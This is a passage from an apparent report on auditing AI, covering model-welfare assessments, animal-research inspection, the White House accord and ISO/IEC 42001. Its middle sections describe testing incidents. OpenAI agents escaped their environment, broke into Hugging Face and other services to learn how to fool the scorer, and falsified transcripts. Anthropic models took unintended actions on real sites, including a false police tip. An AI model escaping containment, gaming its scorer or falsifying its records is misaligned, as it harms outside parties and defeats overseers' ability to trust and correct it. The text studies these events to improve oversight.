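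Public statements about AI consciousness leave an excellent record, but two auditors could easily disagree about which ones are overconfident. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead AI work at Microsoft, writes in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". An auditor who thinks the question is open would call this overconfident, while one who shares Suleyman's view of how the systems work would call it accurate.

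### What AI companies have done by late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed welfare work. Its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, include a welfare assessment. The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 followed what Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) describes as 20 hours of psychiatry for the model. An outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, also assessed Mythos Preview. According to *Eleos AI Research*, a short online summary, the reviewers relied mainly on what the model told them in interviews. They found it much less suggestible on welfare topics than the older Claude Opus 4, and noted that it often spoke as though it had experiences, then qualified the claim.

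Anthropic later corrected its account of these findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Outside review had a modest advantage here, because it provided a separate document to check the company's summary against. The welfare chapter for Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, has no section on an outside review.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5.1 about 25 times on each of 41 questions, roughly a thousand interviews in all. On questions about potentially unpleasant parts of its situation, Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings at 4.41 on average, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is highly positive. Its answers were fairly stable, differing by 0.69 points between interviewers who led it in a positive direction and those who led it in a negative one.

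Stable answers may still be false. In 93.9 percent of its responses, Mythos 5.1 warned that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doubts that this reflects advanced self-awareness and suggests that the model may have learned the idea from training data that discuss the problem. In another test, the model had to choose between being helpful and receiving a welfare measure, such as being told about its harmful mistakes. It chose the welfare measure in 25 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell how much the model's welfare, character, tone or awareness of being tested contributes to such differences.

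Context can also change the answers. Opus 5 estimated a 41 percent chance that it was a moral patient, a being with moral status. With access to internal documents and a draft of its system card, it estimated 15 to 35 percent. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, calls this "stacking the deck", but the lower estimate could equally reflect better information.

Anthropic has also committed to preserving model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and now consults unfinished versions of its models during training. *Is AI conscious?* (Elgan, 2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the company's usage policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Claude since 12 November 2026. Outsiders can verify only some of these measures.

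| Anthropic's practice | What an outsider can check | What stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare chapters in system cards | Whether they appear, and which methods they describe | Results that the company left out |
| Interviews with the model | The published questions, which anyone can put to the public version | The original transcripts |
| Tracking distress during training | The published summary | The training logs |
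| Consulting unfinished versions | The published summary | The answers, and whether staff acted on them |
| Preserving model weights | Whether an old model is still on offer | The stored files |
| Ban on cruelty to Claude | The wording and the start date | How often the company enforces it |

The interviews are the easiest to repeat, because Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and differs only in its safeguards. The public currently has only Anthropic's word that it preserves the weights of retired models, but an auditor could easily check this if given access. Anthropic could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when it retires a model, and the auditor could recompute the fingerprint every year.

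OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI told them in 2025 not to claim confidently that they have or lack subjective experience. Anyone with an account can test whether ChatGPT follows this rule, but the rule governs what the model writes, not how OpenAI treats it. *AI Welfare Before Certainty* (Bartak, 2026) also distinguishes OpenAI's published policy on uncertainty from the operational commitments Bartak would like to see.

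Suleyman rejects the whole enterprise. He argues that by training Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, Anthropic teaches it to act as though it might have rights. He thinks a powerful system that believed this would be much harder to control. His certainty that AIs feel nothing goes beyond the evidence, but his point about training raises a serious problem for any audit based on interviews, because the only interviewee is a system that the developer being audited has influenced.

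### How animal research came to be inspected

Laboratory animals, like AI systems, cannot file complaints. The modern rules that protect these animals were shaped by the "three Rs", which the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch introduced in their 1959 book *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*. Replacement means using a method without animals wherever one will do. Reduction means using as few animals as the scientific aim allows. Refinement means changing procedures and care to minimise pain and distress. Butlin and Lappas discuss the three Rs in their paper.

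Britain had required licences for painful animal experiments since 1876, so a system of enforcement already existed when Russell and Burch wrote. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 replaced the old law and required separate licences for the person, the project and the place. Amendments in force since 2013 added the three Rs to the Act by name, more than fifty years after their book was published.

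The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, part of the Home Office, regulates animal experiments in England, Scotland and Wales. Its inspectors weigh a project's expected harm against its benefit before they approve it. The three Rs are conditions of the licences, and each project has a limit on how severely the animals may suffer. If researchers exceed that limit or think they probably have, they must notify the unit as soon as possible. Setting the limit requires a moral judgement, but the inspectors make it beforehand, so the researchers have a definite limit to comply with.

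In 2024, the unit audited 68 of 134 licensed establishments, ten of them without notice, and confirmed 146 breaches. The establishments had reported 69 percent of these themselves, and compulsory notices about project limits revealed another 25 percent. Audits uncovered only four breaches, or 3 percent. The figures don't include breaches that nobody found or that the prospect of an audit prevented. But they suggest that a duty to report, backed by the threat of losing a licence, produces far more information than occasional audits.

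The unit counted 22,204 animals in these cases, but about 70 percent of them were in a single building with faulty temperature and humidity control, where five animals suffered as a result. Across all cases, 189 animals suffered more than brief, mild pain or distress. Three quarters of the cases ended with only an inspector's advice, although the unit can revoke licences and refer serious cases for prosecution. Animal Aid, a campaign group, says that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming an animal in a laboratory.

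The United States relies more on committees inside the institutions. Two 1985 federal laws led to today's animal care and use committees, which include a veterinarian and someone from outside the institution. The committees review proposed experiments, inspect facilities every six months and can suspend work. Researchers must consider alternatives to painful procedures. However, the Animal Welfare Act does not cover rats and mice bred for research. Institutions that take money from the Public Health Service must protect them anyway, but a private company that pays for its own mouse studies can fall outside both sets of rules. In the British figures, rats and mice made up 97 percent of the animals in confirmed breaches.

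### Auditing procedures before anyone can measure suffering

An obvious objection to extending any of this to AI is that an audit could not show whether a system was suffering. A company could keep equally good records of an experiment that torments a conscious system and one that only changes numbers in a computer, and the two audits would come out the same. Inspectors of animal laboratories can see that a mouse has stopped eating or holds itself oddly, and they know roughly what this means from its nervous system and its response to painkillers. An AI system's expressions of pain, however, may be an imitation of human writing.

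Animal law offers a partial answer, because legislators did not wait for scientists to agree on who can suffer. The British Act covers all living vertebrates except humans and, since 2013, all cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. Some biologists still deny that fish feel pain, but legislators made the uncertain judgement once, for a whole category, so an inspector only has to recognise that an animal is a fish. More than half of the 189 animals that the unit classed as suffering in 2024 were fish.

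A similar rule for AI could cover experiments that deliberately expose advanced models to something a person would find painful or frightening, such as the game in which a model gives up points to avoid a "painful" penalty. Replacement would require the researchers to explain in writing why a neutral penalty, or a much simpler program, could not answer their question. Reduction would require them to justify the number of runs, and they would have to decide what counts as one subject. Anthropic treats each running instance of a model as a possible moral patient, which would make its thousand interviews a thousand subjects. Researchers could define a subject differently, but once they have chosen a definition, an auditor can check the number.

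Refinement, the part of animal welfare that most directly reduces suffering, is harder to transfer to AI models. A veterinarian knows that an anaesthetic dulls an animal's pain, but if researchers change the instructions in the game from "severe pain" to "mild discomfort", nobody knows whether this spares the model any suffering. The reply to the objection therefore works well for justification, numbers and records, but poorly for refinement.

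Auditing the available measures of welfare could make matters worse. If a standard required a model to show little distress during training, a developer could comply by removing impossible tasks or by training the model not to mention distress, and the second method might be cheaper. Anthropic has not decided which concerns it should address by changing Claude's circumstances and which by changing how Claude relates to them, but a pass mark would reward companies for either change if it lowered the distress score.

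Procedural rules have drawbacks too. They take up researchers' time, and official paperwork about the welfare of software may encourage people to believe that machines have feelings, a belief Suleyman fears. Bartak's condition that each precaution must justify the burden it imposes is reasonable here. It supports requiring a register and a written justification for the few experiments designed to provoke distress, rather than an ethics committee for every software test.

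Both sides might support an inexpensive requirement that developers keep a complete record of the training material that tells a model what to say about its own feelings and consciousness, and show it to an outside reviewer. Suleyman calls for shared norms on how companies write and use such documents, and Mythos 5.1 objected most consistently to training that shapes its reports about itself. The reviewer could use the record to establish whether such training had taken place, even though nobody yet knows whether the model has feelings or is conscious.

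## OpenAI's 2026 testing incident and the White House accord

Developers' tests of what their models can do can also hurt people outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit flaws in software. AI agents running on these models left their closed environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this; they were trying to get a good score on the test.

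In its technical report on the incident, published that August, OpenAI states that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and accessed some of its internal data. They also attacked one other company's service and used login details belonging to people unconnected to the test. The incident did not affect the data of OpenAI's own customers.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

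OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an earlier run of the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an internal system failed, responders followed up another alarm and discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of that system. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs over two days and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

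Agents were on the internet again by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, informed Hugging Face and told the public the next day.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It also reports that its incident-response leaders did not know in early July that the agents were using a shared message board, although an internal team had seen such messages in May. According to a harsher New York Times report, summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, staff had raised concerns about the models' security months earlier, and the company ignored them while executives called for faster testing.

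### Which rule the test had to meet

The people running the test did not clearly break any written rule. OpenAI's report describes the closed environment as designed to balance security against usefulness, with restrictions that varied by type of work. The report presents the 27 June decision to let the run continue as a judgement by whoever was on call. An auditor reviewing the file afterwards would find that decision but would need a criterion to compare it with.

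Precise rules, such as the sample requirements for agent tests, would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI could probably have passed the check that tries to connect to an unlisted address, because the agents escaped by a route that no routine check would have tried. The trouble in May began during training, and the sample requirements cover only tests. The June alarm concerned OpenAI's own research environment, which the company could have listed as a permitted system. The duty to stop would have clearly applied only from 8 July, and OpenAI did not detect the activity for another eleven days.

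A stop rule suited to this case would have to take effect earlier. It could require staff to halt any training run or test in which an agent gains access, or contacts another agent, in a way the plan does not allow. A named person outside the testing team would then have to sign before the run resumed. The file for each of the three warnings would show either a signature or a breach of the rule. Such a rule is much easier to draft after the incident than before it, though, which is a point in favour of the vaguer guideline that researchers should avoid harming third parties. Anyone who took that guideline seriously on 27 June had a reason to ask where the agents might go next.

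Before the attack, only OpenAI's own staff were in a position to check any of this. General laws against breaking into computers did apply, but courts enforce them after the damage is done, and they are difficult to use when no human intended the intrusion. According to Duball, a class-action lawsuit in San Francisco alleges that the incident violated California's law on unauthorised computer access and that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. State laws on frontier AI may also have covered the incident.

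### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to examine what the agents had done: METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, presents the results. It is 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own report, released the same day, is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

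OpenAI deserves credit for opening a live investigation to outsiders during what was presumably a very bad month. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. The visit was planned for two days, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. The investigators took no fee, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent".

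The investigation was still severely limited. Three people worked on the premises for six days in total. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the events of May, nor did it cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry or the repairs it planned. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, the investigators also had no access to the unreleased model on which 95 percent of the agents ran.

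The amount of material was another obstacle. About 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators also had some 1,300 very long transcripts to read. They write that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". Jackson and Ford add that the AI was Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Greenblatt also wrote that the team's understanding "shifted greatly during our last time on premises", when it had a much more complete dataset. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have confidently published a different account.

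The agents believed that the test's scoring system would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Financial auditors know that managers may have altered the books, and AI agents may likewise alter the records of their own tests. This is a strong reason to keep the log somewhere the agents cannot reach.

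The investigation still changed what people know about the incident. An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, describes the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the roughly 700 agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers in the next test would therefore not remove this incentive.

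#### Whether it was an audit

The investigation fits part of ISO's definition of an audit. It was well documented, with an unusually frank account of its own weaknesses, and the investigators had no responsibility for the systems they examined. But they had no criteria to judge OpenAI against. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, and the answers could not show whether OpenAI had met a requirement. The investigators were there to study the models' behaviour, while an auditor would have wanted to question the people who let the run continue on 27 June and those who restarted testing on 7 July.

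The investigators' independence can also be disputed. They could freely describe the scope and terms of their work, but they wrote that beyond this "OpenAI was able to redact any non-public information". Their private report to the company quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. One commenter on the copy posted to the discussion forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense".

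OpenAI probably did not have full control over the text, since it would hardly have let through the passages about falsified transcripts and missing data. But the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident, and they admit that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything. An inspector with a legal right of entry, however, would not have to worry about being invited back. Cotra also wrote publicly that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

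Two proposals would make outside scrutiny more regular. METR wants companies to log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developers' intentions, and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what permissions those agents have and how well aligned its models are, with a clear route for escalating concerns. An evaluator already working inside the company on 26 May might have connected the warnings. However, the company would still decide whether to admit the evaluator, and someone would still have to write the criteria.

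### Anthropic's models on real websites

Anthropic's tests also reached outsiders. In September 2026 it reported four cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

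A trial connection before the test would have caught this problem within seconds, though it would probably have missed OpenAI's. It is less clear who should have made that connection. One outside partner had built all four evaluations, and Anthropic ran its models in them, so each could have assumed that the other had checked. A rule can prevent this kind of confusion by naming a responsible person in advance.

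Anthropic then added an automatic monitor, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that watches for models trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also searched recent evaluations of unreleased models and found further configuration mistakes that models had made use of, though none had compromised an outside system.

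A broader report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, followed on 9 October. In it, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, another model under test had submitted visa applications.

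Anthropic described the impact as minimal, which seems right for a tip that nobody acted on, but it still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An auditor could check this rule because an evaluation either has a live connection or doesn't. For now, only Anthropic can check it, and Anthropic can lift it at any time. The suspension applies only to evaluations, while the report also covers internal use. Testing without the internet also means Anthropic learns less about how a model will behave once customers connect it.

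### What would break the accord

On 29 September, between Anthropic's two disclosures, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's now-preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of controls and audits.

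The accord first covers internal controls. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model pursues what its developers want) during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. Because the text sets no level of performance, a company that monitored badly might not be in breach, although one that did no monitoring clearly would be. The text also does not name testing before release, the stage at which the agents attacked Hugging Face, so a company's lawyer could dispute whether it counts as training.

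The same layer also contains the accord's firmest sentence: companies should ensure that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. One confirmed intrusion is enough to show a breach, however good the company's controls were, and the victim usually has the evidence. If the accord had existed in July, Hugging Face could have proved a breach from its own server records. No other part of the accord lets outsiders do this. But no developer can guarantee that its models will never intrude, and a company that expects punishment for every incident has a reason to keep quiet about those nobody else has noticed. British regulators of animal experiments deal with this by making reporting mandatory and treating most reported breaches leniently.

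The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company has fixed the problems it found. The evidence would be a dated list of problems and repairs. A known problem listed without a repair would show a breach, and OpenAI's file for 27 June might have been an example. But the accord does not say how quickly a company must act, and the company itself keeps the list.

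The next layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working. Outsiders can establish whether a company has hired one, but the term covers both evaluators, who may test only the model, and auditors, who may review only the company's procedures. The METR and Redwood investigation would not have been enough for this layer on its own, because it covered what the agents did but not the company's response and repairs.

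Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. The committee's minutes would show whether it met and what it received. US stock exchanges define when a director of a listed company counts as independent, so an auditor could use their definition. That definition would not settle everything, because a controlling shareholder can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee the company, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta, where he holds most of the voting power. The auditor's report also stops at the committee, so the public may never learn of a breach that the auditor has found.

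### "Morally binding"

If one of these breaches came to light, the White House would have no announced mechanism for enforcing the commitments, according to Duball. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

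The accord gives nobody the power to penalise a company that breaks it, so it is only a moral obligation. Such an obligation can still influence people, particularly when they have signed it in front of cameras. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies that deceive consumers and would be the obvious agency to act on a broken public promise. The FTC could still try to sue, and it would have an easier case against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor than against one whose auditor was poor.

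Defenders reply that the accord was never meant to be the final arrangement. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start." The accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, a task for which some want a permanent industry body. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves questions unanswered. The framework is also public, whereas three weeks earlier a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group for responsible AI, had urged Trump to release a different voluntary framework, under which the government reviews frontier models confidentially.

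This hope has a precedent in the US health department's guidelines on research with human subjects, which became regulations within three years. But Congress was then pressing for change, and the department paid for much of the research. The politics of 2026 are less favourable. According to Duball, Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI. Mittelstadt's worry that signing principles gives legislators a reason to delay regulation fits these circumstances. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

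The accord names the parts that a law would need, and a legislator could already copy its four layers into a bill. Until such a law passes, it seems a mistake to count the accord as oversight.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

A law that copied the third layer word for word would have the same main defect. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it assesses. Another might agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the serious risks, then show customers the favourable report.

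Desai has a commercial interest in this argument, since her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments. Tighter rules on who may do the work would probably bring it business and exclude some competitors. But the gap is real, and the METR and Redwood investigation illustrates it. By Desai's standards, the investigators did very well at disclosing their commercial relationship with OpenAI, explaining their methods and stating what they had not been able to examine. They did worse on editorial control and outside review, since the client could redact the report and their own description mentions no outside review of its quality before publication.

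Accreditation would not settle who should do this work. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, that assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, and that neither background is enough by itself. A firm with decades of experience certifying corporate security might have read OpenAI's incident files carefully and still missed what 1,200 agents were saying to each other. Desai cites as progress a new service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. She also warns that assessments must remain affordable for smaller developers.

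Assessors depend on the companies they assess under either model. Schellman's clients pay for its assessments. METR refuses payment but relies on companies' goodwill for access, and its investigators spoke candidly about the pressure this put on them. Under a definition of independence based only on fees, METR would rate highly despite that pressure.

### The first deadlines

Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, formally adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force's first action had been to respond to the Claude visa applications. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned, without mentioning a penalty, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

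The accord set no deadlines. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published deadlines that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The right-hand column below adds what would show that a company had missed each one.

| Deadline | Commitment | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No team, or no staff assigned to it |
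| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No signed contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | No public announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | No approved document |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, which would check whether the company is keeping the accord | Hardly anything, since the company only has to try |

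These dates make the accord much easier to audit. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" has a responsible party, an observable act, a threshold and a record, so it passes all four tests of auditability. The pledges are still voluntary, and as of 6 December none of the deadlines had passed, so the timetable was the only evidence of compliance.

The timetable sets a deadline for hiring the auditors, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for them to finish. It is also unclear what they will examine. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor's coverage, the "key areas" the new controls must monitor are not yet fully defined. Each company will write its own minimum standards, so six auditors could each apply different criteria and all report success.

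The order of the dates creates another difficulty, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply. A company could use that month to ask its new auditor to help draft the standards. The auditor would then be assessing its own work, the conflict of interest that Desai wants the rules to exclude.

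## A certifiable standard: ISO/IEC 42001

The companies in the White House accord have pledged to hire auditors a month before they must have internal standards for those auditors to apply. An outside standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is already available. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and it is the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies adopt it voluntarily, and those that want a certificate pay an outside body to audit them against it.

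### What the standard requires

ISO defines a management system as the connected elements an organisation uses to set its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. For AI, these elements might include an approval procedure for new models, a register of risks, a list of who decides what, and a yearly meeting where senior managers review the results. The standard applies to these arrangements, not to the AI models themselves.

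The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical national edition, contains seven clauses of requirements, all of which an organisation must meet to be certified.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Evidence an auditor might request |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Decide which activities the management system covers | The written scope |
| Leadership | Issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy and a list of roles |
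| Planning | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and plan how to assess risks and effects on people | The criteria and the assessment procedure |
| Support | Provide resources and competent staff | Training and employment records |
| Operation | Carry out the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes arise | Dated assessments |
| Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have top management review them | Audit reports and minutes |
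| Improvement | Correct failures, find their causes and look for similar ones | A log of corrective actions |

The standard's Annex A contains a further 38 controls, according to Sigman (2025), whose article *ISO 42001* draws on his work as an auditor at Schellman. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a channel for staff to report concerns or a record of where training data came from. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38. It compares them with its own risks and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies what it includes and leaves out. Annex B repeats the controls with "should" in place of "shall" and adds advice on carrying them out, which organisations can depart from without explaining why.

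Most of these requirements have a responsible party, an observable act and a record. Their thresholds are weaker, because the organisation usually sets its own. It must have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it decides which risks are acceptable. Its AI objectives have to be measurable only "if practicable".

### One certificate from application to renewal

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, combines the clauses of both standards.

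The company first chooses a scope, which may be the whole business or a single product line. The certifier must make sure that this scope includes every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. A company that certifies its chatbot should therefore not be able to leave out the team that trains it, but it could leave out a different system, such as an unreleased research model.

The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors mainly review documents to see how the company has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. Sigman writes that this typically takes a day or two. The second stage lasts about one to three weeks, depending on the scope, and tests whether the company does what its documents describe. Auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records. They must tell the company that checking samples leaves some uncertainty.

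The company knows the dates in advance and can object to particular auditors. It can also ask to keep sensitive material, such as source code, out of the audit. The certifier must then decide whether an adequate audit is still possible, and must not go ahead if it isn't.

When the evidence shows that the company has not met a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify that the company has corrected it before granting a certificate. If the certifier cannot verify this within six months, it must repeat the second stage. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable correction plan is enough. The people who carried out the audit may not make the final decision.

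A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the company needs a full recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses a surveillance audit. If the company still does not resolve the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

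How much losing a certificate hurts a company depends on who asked for it. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires one from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, so those suppliers could also lose business. A company that sought a certificate mainly for publicity has less to fear, partly because the audit report is confidential. Outsiders can normally ask the certifier for a certificate's scope and status, but not for the nonconformities the auditors found. In this respect, the public learned more from METR and Redwood's redacted report on OpenAI than it would from a typical certification.

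### One impact assessment, from requirement to finding

Suppose a company offers a chatbot for people in debt and wants to test a version that urges them more forcefully to agree to a repayment plan. A control in Annex A requires the company to assess and document the potential effects of its AI systems on individuals throughout each system's life cycle. The clause on operation also requires a new assessment when the company proposes a significant change. Annex B recommends considering people's psychological well-being, their finances and the needs of groups such as elderly people.

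The company has adopted the control and written a procedure that requires the product manager to update the impact assessment before any change in how the chatbot tries to persuade customers. An auditor picks five such changes from the software log and asks for their assessments. Four are in order. The fifth is dated 20 March, but the new version it covers reached 5,000 customers on 3 March. The product manager explains that the team considered this release a trial, not a change.

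The auditor records a nonconformity, citing the requirement, the log entry and the late assessment. Auditors must not suggest the cause or the solution, so the company has to work these out itself. It discovers that two other trials also lacked assessments, and it changes its software to block any trial without one. The finding would probably be minor if the company had overlooked one case, but it could well be major if the company never assessed trials at all. At the next surveillance audit, the auditor checks whether the block works.

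The outcome would be different if the product manager had finished the assessment on time and concluded that the new version posed no significant risk to customers. The auditor could object if the manager was not competent to make that judgement, or had ignored something that the company's procedure covers. But the auditor would not normally test the chatbot on people in debt to see whether it frightened them. None of the 38 controls requires the company to ask customers for consent either, so it could perfectly document an experiment that a university ethics committee would reject.

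### Who checks the certifier

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates under the standard, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on European and transatlantic policy. An accreditation body then checks the certifiers in much the same way as they check their clients. According to Sigman, it reviews their procedures, watches their auditors during a real audit and repeats these checks every year. On NABCB's checklist, a certifier has to identify which of its documents meets each clause, and an assessor marks "yes" or "no".

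ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, in July 2025. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year's experience with AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training, and some experience of auditing other management systems. One year of AI experience is not much preparation for auditing a company that trains the most capable models. The rules partly make up for this by requiring the team as a whole to have the skills for the client's particular technology and to be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. They also prohibit certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, which would exclude an auditor who had helped to write the client's standards.

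A body without accreditation can still sell certificates. BSI, Britain's national standards body, presented the new rules as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Sigman recalls that before ISO had published the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, one organisation claimed to be the first to hold a certificate.

Accreditation began earlier in the United States than in Britain. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, reports that the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, ten months before the special rules for AI certifiers appeared. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) granted its first to BSI, which both publishes standards and certifies companies. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025. CEPA dates it to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management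 system certification* (2026) also covered it, but that seems to be the date of later publicity.

### What the large AI companies have certified

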